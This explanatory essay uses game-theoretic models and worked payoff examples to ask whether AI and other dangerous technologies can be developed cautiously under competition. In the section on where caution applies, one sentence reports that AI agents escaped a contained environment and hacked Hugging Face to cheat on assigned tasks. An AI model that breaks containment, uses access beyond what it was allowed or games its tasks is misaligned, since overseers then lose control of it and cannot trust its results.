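# Whether dangerous technologies can be developed safely under competition

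## What a safe path means, and when caution is stable

Some technologies are both valuable and dangerous, and part of the danger comes from how fast people develop them. Examples include genetic engineering, nuclear power, industrial chemistry and many weapons. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the main one today. A society facing such a technology has three broad options: abandon it, race to develop it as fast as possible regardless of safety, or take a safe path and develop it no faster than the means of keeping it safe.

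The safe path is meant to provide most of the benefit at a fraction of the risk, but it requires caution. Caution here means any safety measure that sacrifices speed, money or position, such as testing, delay, withholding a release or slower research. That sacrifice can be large among competitors, because a rival who doesn't make it moves ahead.

Slower development is also not necessarily safer. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan separates two sources of danger in AI development. "Step hazard" comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and "state hazard" comes from having a system of a given strength in use. (A hazard is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet; 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year.) Slower development gives researchers more time to learn before each new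 level of capability, but it also exposes everyone to the state hazard of each level for longer. In Gan's model, if all the danger comes from systems in use and stronger systems are no more dangerous than weaker ones, delay only adds months of exposure. Pacing, which means slowing development so that safety work keeps up, is therefore a bet that researchers will use the extra time to learn how to make systems safer.

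### Joy, Kurzweil and the problem of rivals

The modern dispute dates from April 2000, when Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired* (Joy 2000). Joy singled out genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics because their products might copy themselves, and because small groups could misuse them with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons had required. He judged defensive shields to be about as dangerous as the things they would stop. The only alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

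Joy knew that competition was an obstacle to a safe path. An arms race over these technologies was perhaps the greatest risk, he wrote, because such a race is very hard to end once it begins, and this time commerce rather than war would drive it. He took hope from the United States' decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. As Joy tells it, the reasoning was that such weapons are very hard to invent but easy to copy, so inventing them would have made the inventor less safe. He admitted that checking compliance would be much harder for technologies with large commercial markets, where forbidden and legitimate work look alike.

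The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, replied that October in *Promise + Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He agreed that the technologies were dangerous but opposed abandoning them broadly. Doing so, he argued, would cancel treatments for cancer and other diseases, and in a competitive world it would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". It would also push the work underground, leaving deadly expertise only to terrorists and other irresponsible people. He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists build nothing able to copy itself in a natural environment, combined with regulation and technical defences. He took some comfort from computer viruses, whose damage he put at well under 0.1% of the benefit of the networks they infect.

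Kurzweil thought that he and Joy disagreed only about how finely to draw the line between what to develop and what to abandon. But his economic argument also applies to delay. If competition makes abandoning a technology suicidal for a company, a costly delay also harms the company, though less, so it has some reason to refuse that too. Kurzweil did not explain who would pay for careful development while others hurried. Joy's example partly answers this. On Joy's account, the United States gave up biological weapons because it expected to be safer without them, so it did not need anyone else to promise the same.

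### When caution is stable

Caution is stable when no actor gains by dropping it, given what the others are doing. This definition is based on the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor gains by changing only its own. The idea is central to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, so a situation can have more than one. An equilibrium also need not be anyone's favourite outcome.

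A second idea is Gan's hazard externality, the part of the danger an actor creates that falls on others and that the actor therefore ignores. In economics, an externality is a harm that falls on people other than those who cause it, such as smoke from a factory chimney.

A small example illustrates the two ideas. Two rivals, A and B, each choose to be careful or reckless. If both are careful, each gets 3. If only one is reckless, it takes the market and gets 4, while the careful one gets 0. If both are reckless, they weaken each other and get 1 each. There is also a possible disaster, which would reduce each rival's payoff by L, whoever caused it. Its probability is zero if both are careful, 20% if one is reckless and 30% if both are. The tables give average payoffs, A's first. With L = 3, a lone reckless actor gets 4 minus 20% of 3, which is 3.4.

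With L = 3, recklessness always pays:

| L = 3 | B careful | B reckless |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | −0.6, 3.4 |
| A reckless | 3.4, −0.6 | 0.1, 0.1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3.4 by being reckless and 3 by being careful. If B is reckless, A gets 0.1 by being reckless and −0.6 by being careful. B faces the same payoffs, so both end up reckless and get 0.1 each, although both would have got 3 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 1950. The name comes from a story about two prisoners who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but who both do worse if both confess than if both keep silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs to reach this result.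 Trust would not change the result, because even if A were certain that B would be careful, A would still gain 0.4 by being reckless.

With L = 7, mutual caution and mutual recklessness are both stable:

| L = 7 | B careful | B reckless |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | −1.4, 2.6 |
| A reckless | 2.6, −1.4 | −1.1, −1.1 |

A reckless actor facing a careful one now gets 2.6, less than the 3 it would get from caution. But a careful actor facing a reckless one gets −1.4, and would get −1.1 if it were reckless too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. The philosopher Brian Skyrms explains in *The Stag Hunt* that the rational choice in this game depends on what each player believes the other will do. Here, caution is the better choice for A if A thinks B is at least 43% likely to be careful. This threshold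 falls as the disaster gets worse, from 82% at L = 5.5 to 11% at L = 9.

With L = 12, caution always pays:

| L = 12 | B careful | B reckless |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | −2.4, 1.6 |
| A reckless | 1.6, −2.4 | −2.6, −2.6 |

A does slightly better by staying careful, even against a reckless rival (−2.4 versus −2.6). Neither actor needs a treaty or trust in the other to stay careful. Joy's account of the American decision on biological weapons fits this pattern.

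The switches come at L = 5 and L = 10 because recklessness always brings a private gain of 1, but it adds 20 percentage points of danger when the rival is careful and only 10 when the rival is already reckless. This difference creates the stag hunt between the two values. If two reckless actors ran a 40% risk instead of 30%, both switches would come at L = 5 and the stag hunt would vanish. So whether there is a range of L where trust matters depends partly on the technical question of how much danger a second reckless actor adds.

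The hazard externality moves the switches too. At L = 3, a reckless A facing a careful B gains 1 and adds 0.6 to its own expected loss from disaster. It adds another 0.6 to B's, which it ignores. If each actor counted the other's disaster losses as its own, the switches would come at 2.5 and 5. The game at L = 3 would then be a stag hunt, and at L = 7 caution would always pay. (A disaster that also strikes bystanders makes the gap wider, since neither player counts their losses.)

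Real rivals also meet more than once, which the tables leave out. If a prisoner's dilemma repeats with no fixed end, the players can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect forever after the first betrayal, as Nash noted in comments on Flood and Dresher's work. The threat works only if there is a next round that matters, so it loses much of its force if one win or one disaster ends the contest.

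### Which game, and who thinks so

Most of the disagreement over whether caution can survive competition is about which payoff table applies, and informed people give different answers for AI. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (September 2026), Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, writes that the leading AI companies seem to view their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between states to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks) is a stag hunt, or "trust dilemma", because a technology powerful enough to be worth racing for is also powerful enough to ruin the winner.

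In a model by Roussel and colleagues, whether two rival states race or pause depends on how bad losing control of the technology would be compared with winning safely. The model, from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gives a winner that raced a 15% chance of losing control. When the states are level, the winner takes everything, and both know fairly well what the technology requires, they race if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, and above that, both pause. This is the same sequence as in the three tables, though the boundaries depend on guesses about quantities that nobody has measured. If one state is ahead, it may prefer to pause while the one behind races because it still sees a chance to overtake.

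Actors respond to the danger they perceive, as Roussel and colleagues stress. Suppose that A estimates L at 7 and B estimates it at 3. B will be reckless whatever A does. A knows this, and at L = 7 the best response to a reckless rival is to be reckless too. If both actors had believed that L was 7, they could have stayed careful, but one actor with a low enough estimate can start the race, even if that estimate is wrong. If A estimated L at 12, A would stay careful, but B would still be reckless.

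### Where caution can apply in AI

The tables treat caution as a single choice, but a frontier developer (a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability of the time) makes that choice at several stages. First, it trains a model. Thousands of specialised chips adjust billions of numerical settings until the model predicts text well, and further training rewards it for following instructions and completing tasks. Staff then use the model inside the company to write software, run experiments and help build the next model. Finally, the company releases the model to selected customers or to everyone, either as a service it can switch off or as a file that anyone can download and nobody can recall.

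A developer can delay a training run or stop it for tests, restrict what the model can access on the company's own computers, and postpone or narrow the release. Withholding a release gives up revenue but may leave the company's technical position intact, while slower training gives up its lead, the time by which it is ahead of the next developer. Training, safety research and serving customers use the same chips, as Gan notes, so more of one means less of the others. Caution at release comes too late for some dangers. According to Martin, AI agents at the developer OpenAI broke out of a contained environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on tasks OpenAI had assigned them.

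People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Some hold that the prisoner's dilemma is the normal case, and formal models of technology races support them. Others expect rivals who share a danger to restrain themselves once they see it clearly. A third group, closer to Kurzweil, wants careful developers to stay at the frontier, because their withdrawal would leave it to less careful ones. Those who follow Joy want to stop, while others want to go faster and count delay itself as a harm. Much of the disagreement is about evidence: how much damage one reckless actor can do, how other dangerous technologies fared, and how AI companies have behaved when caution meant giving something up, including after several of their leaders called for slower development in 2026. The rest is about whether anyone can change the payoffs. In the L = 3 table, a penalty above 0.7 for recklessness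 would make caution the better choice whatever the rival did, provided that somebody could detect recklessness and enforce the penalty on both rivals.

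## The case that competition makes caution unstable

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of the AI developer Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei, chief executive of its rival Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange and ask why coordination is hard if both men want it.

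In the strongest version of this argument, competition discourages caution even among developers who are neither greedy nor foolish. A developer that holds a model back for three months of tests immediately loses customers and perhaps its lead, and it bears those losses alone. The delay somewhat lowers the chance of a disaster that may never happen, and most of that benefit goes to other people. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous system anyway, the delay may hardly reduce the danger. A well-informed person who dreads the disaster can therefore conclude that slowing down alone would seriously harm their company and protect almost nobody.

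The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the hazard externality as an ordinary market failure that competition makes worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how the pressure spreads. One company cuts its testing to release sooner, which improves its expected position at the others' expense, and the others cut their testing to match. They all end up investing less in safety than they would like, with their relative positions about the same as before.

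### How much safety a race leaves

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives an early mathematical version of the argument. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The model leaves out any disaster that a losing team might cause.

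A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Ability has a maximum of µ, which determines how much it matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 10, abandoning all safety adds 1 to a team's score, while differences in ability can change the score by up to 10. If µ is 0.1, a team that abandons a little safety overtakes almost everyone.

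In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, not even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the state of AI research at the time, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. (It is also the safest version, because in this model knowledge of capabilities adds to the danger.)

Since all the teams are in the same position, the natural equilibrium to look for is one where they all choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

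The team's range of possible scores moves up by ε. The team loses a thin slice at the bottom, where it would almost never have won, and gains an equally thin slice at the top, where it beats everyone. Each slice has probability ε/µ, so the team's chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain is εse/µ.

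The cost arises when the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. Its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. At equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(ne).

Under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, safety cannot exceed 1, so every team takes full precautions if µ is at least ne. Otherwise, the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(ne).

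Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both start at total safety. A team that cuts its safety by ε gains ε and loses only ε/2, so both cut. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner's AI is less likely to work. The gain and the loss are equal when safety, s, reaches 0.5, and the teams stop there with a 50% risk of disaster. With five teams, the loss from a cut is only ε/5, since each team expects to win one time in five, so safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

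| Risk of disaster, µ = 1 | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 teams | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 10 teams | 90% | 80% | 50% |

Nobody has measured µ or e for any real technology, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model is useful because it explains why extra teams add danger. A team's precautions matter only if it wins, and it wins less often when it has more rivals, but each precaution it skips still raises its chance of winning by the same amount.

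The model sets the payoff from a disaster at 0 and from a success at 1, so the size of the disaster is reflected only in e. Suppose instead that winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −D. Then e equals 1/(1 + D). When D is 1, e is 0.5 and two teams become perfectly safe. Five teams become safe when D reaches 4. In this model, a worse disaster makes every team more careful, as it did in the payoff tables for rivals A and B.

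### When a worse disaster does not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level. Deployment costs I and creates an asset worth V, which is safe with probability p. If it is unsafe, each state loses D. The state that deploys first is the leader, and the other, the follower, gets a share S of the value. Their expected payoffs are:

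- Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I
- Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

The disaster term, (1 − p)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)p), however large D is. But the leader expects to gain only if V exceeds (I + (1 − p)D)/((1 − S)p), which depends on D. When V is between these two values, a range Tan calls the "suicide region", a state deploys even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had.

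Suppose p = 0.8, I = 10, D = 100 and the follower gets nothing. The region then runs from V = 12.5 to V = 37.5. At V = 30 the leader expects −6 and the follower −20, so each state would rather lead. If both continued their safety research until p reached 0.95, the leader would expect 13.5 and the follower −5. Both would be better off waiting, but a state that waits while the other deploys expects −20. Doubling D to 200 leaves the lower boundary at 12.5 and raises the upper one to 62.5, which doubles the region's width. For the same reason, Tan expects that a limited accident, a "warning shot", would not by itself slow the race.

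Good intentions can make this worse. If a state thinks its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, leading has an extra benefit, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. In the example, a difference of five percentage points gives a premium of 5 and lowers the value at which the state deploys from 12.5 to 6.25. The premium grows with D, so the actor most afraid of a disaster can have the most reason to hurry. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, although at most one is right.

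But the cancellation in Tan's comparison depends on the follower's payoff, which assumes that the other state has deployed. If A could count on B to wait, A would be choosing between −6 and roughly zero, and it would wait too. The example is therefore a stag hunt, and the size of the disaster matters again, because a larger D makes deploying less attractive when the rival waits. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of it is enough to make a mutual pause stable.

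Tan replies that such models describe the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. This limits where the models' result applies, because if each side is convinced that the other will not wait, the prospect of a worse disaster will not slow either of them. Tan assumes this conviction and does not derive it.

### How far past a joint stop

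Tan's model is about the moment of deployment, while Fudenberg and Koh ask how far two companies will develop a technology before they stop. Each company advances at the same speed until it stops for good, and each sees immediately when the other stops. A company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and a disaster would permanently end both companies' profits. There is a risk of disaster only while at least one company is still advancing. That risk does not fall as the more advanced company's technology improves, and it rises in the cases worked out here.

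A company deciding whether to continue compares the hazard with the rate at which its profits would grow. Some of that growth comes from having a better product and some from taking customers from its rival. In one version of the model, the better product contributes β and the rival's customers contribute γ/2 when the companies are level, where γ measures how strongly a technical edge shifts the market. Each company therefore has a reason to continue until the hazard reaches β + γ/2. If the two could commit to stopping together, they would stop at β, because one company's gain in customers is the other's loss. Gan likewise separates a contest effect from the hazard externality.

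The gap can be large. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this version with β = 0.3 and a hazard that grows exponentially. With γ = 1 and a starting hazard of 0.2, a joint stop would come after about 1.0 units of development, with a 22% accumulated risk of disaster. The competitive limit comes at about 3.5 units, with a 78% accumulated risk, and no equilibrium stops before about 1.9 units. These values are illustrations, not estimates for AI or any other industry.

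The companies do not race forever here. At the limit, a company would want to stop even if its rival's technology stayed frozen, so whichever stops first can rely on the other to follow. This result is less gloomy than Tan's because the rivals do eventually restrain themselves, though too late. It holds only if each company learns quickly that the other has stopped. If the news is slow enough, racing forever is also an equilibrium.

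It also requires the danger to end when development does. If the hazard persists after development stops, like Gan's state hazard from systems in use, companies respond to how fast it is growing, so a high but constant hazard does not stop them. Companies that already face a serious danger also have less future profit to protect, which Fudenberg and Koh describe as having "nothing left to lose".

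### More firms, less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. In the model, when more companies share the same total resources, a larger part of the total goes to speed and the risk rises. This is a reason to doubt competition policy's usual view that more competitors are an improvement.

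Beyond a critical market size, companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win (quoted in University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). This is close to Tan's reasoning, and the two models agree partly because both assume that staying out of the race gives a company no protection.

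The result about more companies depends on a fixed pool of resources, but a newcomer that brings its own money and chips adds to that pool. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on risk changes direction at the critical market size. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, extra resources can improve safety where there are few competitors, because companies can then do more safety work while also developing faster. A limit on computing power could therefore increase risk in a market with two or three developers.

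### Relaxing the assumptions

The pressure to race is greatest when the winner takes everything, and it can disappear when losing is less painful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, halving the enmity between two teams cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to zero. In Tan's example, giving the follower 40% of the value V raises the point at which a state rushes to deploy from V = 12.5 to V = 62.5. Deployment also becomes worthwhile for the two states together at 62.5. With an equal split, neither state would rush at any value of V. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the competitive limit and the joint stop are the same when a technical edge does not shift the market (γ = 0).

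With many dangerous technologies, the first to finish does not take the whole prize. A chemical company that brings a product to market a year late can still sell it, and so can a nuclear company that opens its plant late. Tan argues that AGI is different because the first system would speed up its owner's progress in every field, including through recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems), and leave the second mover with almost nothing. This is a forecast, and the rest of Tan's argument depends heavily on it. But competitors may race even if the forecast is wrong, as long as they believe it. Partial sharing may not be enough to prevent this danger, because five teams with an enmity of e = 0.5 still run a 60% risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, which would reduce enmity, the number of teams or both.

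A second assumption in Armstrong and colleagues' model is that a team can gain speed only by giving up an equal amount of safety. Real developers can also hire better researchers, buy more chips or find better methods. If such differences in ability matter more, µ is larger and the danger falls. Two teams with e = 1 are perfectly safe once µ reaches 2, but they face a 75% risk at µ = 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest favouring lines of research in which taking risks gains little.

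Safety work may also slow development less than the model assumes, since tests can reveal faults that would have annoyed customers or forced a recall. If each unit of safety reduced speed by only half a unit, the equilibrium would be s = 2µ/(ne). Two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 would then take full precautions, and five would run a 60% risk instead of 80%. The problem remains for expensive precautions that bring the company nothing in return. Even a company that could gain speed in other ways may have to use money and chips that its safety researchers need, the trade-off that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe.

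The third assumption, that each team chooses once, is the least realistic. A developer makes many decisions over several years and can respond to what its rivals do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such responses limit the race, because when one company stops, the other does too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave them all better off. Announcing the plan would not be enough if the company could later profit by abandoning it.

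Repeated choices can also make matters worse. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team lowers its safety slightly in response to the others until they reach the equilibrium. A team that has fallen behind may cut corners to catch up, as the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) says. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time. When the companies are level, both pause if their technology is not too far beyond what safety work can support, and both race if it is too far beyond. If a company that stops can start again, Fudenberg and Koh expect that the threat to resume could make both companies stop before the competitive limit. The same kind of threat could also keep them racing beyond that limit.

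## The case that rivals who share a danger will restrain themselves

A disaster large enough to frighten outsiders would usually also ruin the people who caused it. Some theorists conclude that rivals can restrain one another without goodwill, a treaty or a regulator, because each wants to survive.

The classic version of this view comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who was thinking about nuclear war. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) treated pure conflict, in which the two sides' interests are completely opposed, as a special case that hardly occurs outside a war of extermination. Schelling defined winning as doing well by one's own values, not as doing better than the opponent. Two enemies can therefore both win by avoiding a war that would wreck them both, just as a successful strike does not bankrupt the employer and may never take place. This was not obvious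 to everyone. In a 1980 preface, Schelling recalled that John Strachey, a Marxist economist and former British defence minister, had always thought conflict and common interest were separable until he read the book.

Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, argued that the United States and the Soviet Union both stood to gain from measures that made a panicked or accidental war less likely, because both could suffer losses. He did not think this required trust, and he suspected that pretending to trust each other would make the common interest harder to see. His example was a pause in nuclear testing, which both sides observed without a signed agreement or any means of inspecting each other. Each would probably have resumed testing if the other had. Schelling thought the pause might last, but the Soviet Union began testing again in 1961 and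 the United States soon followed.

Restraint in using nuclear weapons has lasted far longer. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) pointed out that it had also been expensive. During the 1960s, Soviet officials denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet their government spent heavily on the ability to deliver conventional bombs by aircraft, which would have been useless in a war that was bound to turn nuclear. The United States was also pressing its allies to build up their conventional forces. Schelling counted this conventional buildup as arms control, even though the Soviets refused to admit they were taking part.

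He conceded that the sixty years might have been luck. He also gave much of the credit to a clear line between nuclear and other weapons. People regarded even a very small nuclear bomb as nuclear, so everyone would recognise that something had changed if one were used. The speed of research has no such line. While the superpowers refrained from using their weapons, they kept building better ones. The nuclear record is therefore better evidence for restraint in use than for the restraint in development that a safe path requires.

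### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then affiliated with OpenAI, applied similar reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They believed that many AI companies would like to take fewer risks than competition pushes them to take, so the companies themselves have a reason to look for ways to ease that pressure. They used "cooperation" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety; companies can still compete over everything else.

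They name five factors that favour cooperation. One is trust, meaning how likely a company thinks its rival is to cooperate. The others are the payoffs in the four possible outcomes. To show how these factors work, the table takes the earlier example with L = 7, in which A needs to think B at least 43% likely to be careful, and changes one of A's payoffs at a time by 0.2.

| Factor | Change for A | Trust that A needs |
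|---|---|---|
| High trust | A becomes more confident in B | still 43%, but A is likelier to have it |
| Shared upside | mutual caution pays 3.2, up from 3 | 33% |
| Low exposure | caution alone pays −1.2, up from −1.4 | 20% |
| Low advantage | recklessness alone pays 2.4, down from 2.6 | 33% |
| Shared downside | mutual recklessness pays −1.3, down from −1.1 | 20% |

With these numbers, protecting a careful company against a reckless rival does more to encourage care than rewarding both companies for being careful. Customers who pay extra for safe products do some of both. Liability for accidents reduces the advantage of recklessness, while a close race increases it because a small gain in speed is then enough to take first place.

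Trust and incentives also affect each other. If A's reasons to cooperate become stronger and B can see this, B has more reason to expect cooperation and to offer it. A breach sets off the same process in reverse, which is why Askell and colleagues see value in some forgiveness. They concede that real cases are less clear than a payoff table with two choices, because a company can neglect safety without meaning to and rivals may not be able to tell whether it has broken an understanding. But such a table probably makes cooperation look harder than it is, because real rivals meet repeatedly. AI development may also be a continuing contest to stay ahead, with no fixed end.

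### A race against a moving safety line

Fudenberg and Koh model a contest of that kind in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a preprint of September 2026. Two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). One unit of capability is what a firm gains in a year at full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

There is no risk of disaster as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety work has reached. Above that level there is a risk, which may grow as the firm gets further ahead of safety work, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Unlike in the main version of *Racing to Ruin*, a firm can pause and resume, and its existing technology stays dangerous until safety work catches up.

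A firm's profit rises at rate a with its own capability and falls at rate b with its rival's. Since a is larger than b, both firms' profits grow if they advance at the same pace.

The racing strategy is to develop at full speed whatever happens. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms stand:

- If they are level and below the safety line, both race up to it. Once there, both advance at speed g. If they are a moderate distance above it, both pause until safety work catches up, and if they are too far above it, both race.
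- If one is behind, it races to catch up. The leader can push on for a while, then slow down or pause and let its rival draw level. If safety is too far behind, the leader keeps racing.

### What each path is worth

The comparison is simplest when the hazard is the same at any distance above the safety line. Suppose a firm's profit starts at 1 a year and grows at rate q, and the firm discounts future profit at rate r. If the firm also faces a hazard h of losing everything, its expected profits are worth 1/(r + h − q) in total, because a chance of losing future profit reduces its value just as discounting does.

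Two firms that start level on the safety line and pace together face no hazard, and their profits grow at g(a − b). Racing raises the growth rate to a − b but brings the hazard with it:

- Pacing: 1/(r − g(a − b))
- Racing: 1/(r − (a − b) + h)

If r = 0.15, a − b = 0.10 and g = 0.5, pacing is worth ten times the initial annual profit to each firm. Racing is worth 14.3 times that profit if the hazard is 2% a year, and 6.7 times if it is 10%. The two are equal at a hazard of 5%, which cancels the five percentage points that racing adds to growth.

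This comparison shows only which path both firms prefer. For a path to be stable, neither firm may gain by leaving it alone, and that depends on a and b separately. With a = 0.30 and b = 0.20, the model gives these results:

| Hazard | Racing together | Pacing together | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 10 | racing only |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | racing and pacing |
| 20% | 4 | 10 | pacing only |

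At a hazard of 2%, a firm that races gets at least 14.3, even if its rival races too. No threat can make it keep to a pace worth 10, because the worst its rival can do is race. This holds whenever the hazard is below (1 − g)(a − b), which is 5% here.

At 10%, pacing is stable because a firm that speeds up gains no lead. Its rival sees the change at once and races too, leaving the first firm with 6.7 instead of 10. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide progress for a time. But racing is stable as well. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead, on the safety line, and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the safe pace, its own progress adds 15% a year to its profit and its rival's progress takes away 20%, so its profit shrinks by 5% a year. Even if its lead lasted forever, that would be worth only 5, against 6.7 from racing. Both firms would rather be pacing, but neither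 can bring that about by slowing down alone. As in the stag hunt, each needs to expect the other to hold back.

At a hazard of 20%, racing is worth only 4, so a leader gains from slowing down even if its rival never does. The safe time before the rival passes the line is worth more to the leader than the growth it gives up. Both racing therefore stops being an equilibrium once the hazard exceeds (1 − g)a, which is 15% here.

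The range in which both paths are stable has a width of (1 − g)b, where b is the rate at which one firm's progress hurts the other. If a were 0.12 and b 0.02, the range would run only from 5% to 6%, leaving little room for a race that both firms regret. The incentive to continue such a race can also be weak. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives an example with different numbers and a rising hazard. A leader that races from the start gets 0.3448 times its initial annual profit, 1.5% more than the 0.3396 it gets if it slows until its rival catches up and then races again. A modest penalty or reward could lead it to slow down instead.

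Firms that have already gone far beyond the safety line are harder to stop. At a 10% hazard, firms that are level with each other and follow the pacing strategy will pause for up to about 3.2 years while safety work catches up. If the safety work needs longer, they race, because while they wait they face the same hazard as in a race and their profits do not grow.

### Faster safety work and more patient firms

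Faster safety work favours pacing mainly by making it more profitable, since a firm that paces can then grow almost as quickly as one that races. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the lower hazard boundary falls from 5% to 2% and the upper one from 15% to 6%. At a hazard of 10%, both paths were stable when g was 0.5, but only pacing is stable when g is 0.8.

Safety work that nearly keeps up with full-speed development would end the race by itself if crossing the line always brought a sudden jump in danger. But the race can continue if the hazard starts at zero on the line and rises steadily with distance. At g = 0.95, a racing firm moves ahead of safety by only 0.05 units a year, so it gains little from racing, but the danger also grows very slowly. With a = 0.30, b = 0.20 and r = 0.15, both firms racing remains an equilibrium however close g comes to 1, provided that each unit of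 distance adds no more than 1.5 percentage points to the hazard.

Patience matters when the danger grows during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous years. With g = 0.5 and the same steadily rising hazard, firms with a 15% discount rate can sustain pacing once each unit of distance adds about 1.3 percentage points to the hazard. Firms with a 12% discount rate can sustain it once each unit adds about 1.0. If the hazard is constant, patience does not move the boundaries, because the last year of a race is no more dangerous than the first.

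### What the result rests on

None of these numbers is an estimate for AI or any other technology. The model shows that caution can be stable among firms that care only about profit, under certain conditions. One condition is that a disaster ends both firms' profits. If each disaster instead halved a firm's profits and business then went on as before, the firm would treat a 10% hazard as if it were 5%, the point where it no longer prefers pacing. A firm that expected to lose less than half its profits would race.

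The firms also count only their own losses. At a hazard of 4%, racing is worth 11.1 to each firm and pacing is worth 10, so they race, and the chance of a disaster within ten years is 33%. Their disregard for society's losses (the hazard externality) causes this, not rivalry, since a single owner of both firms would not choose to pace either. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms counted any of those losses.

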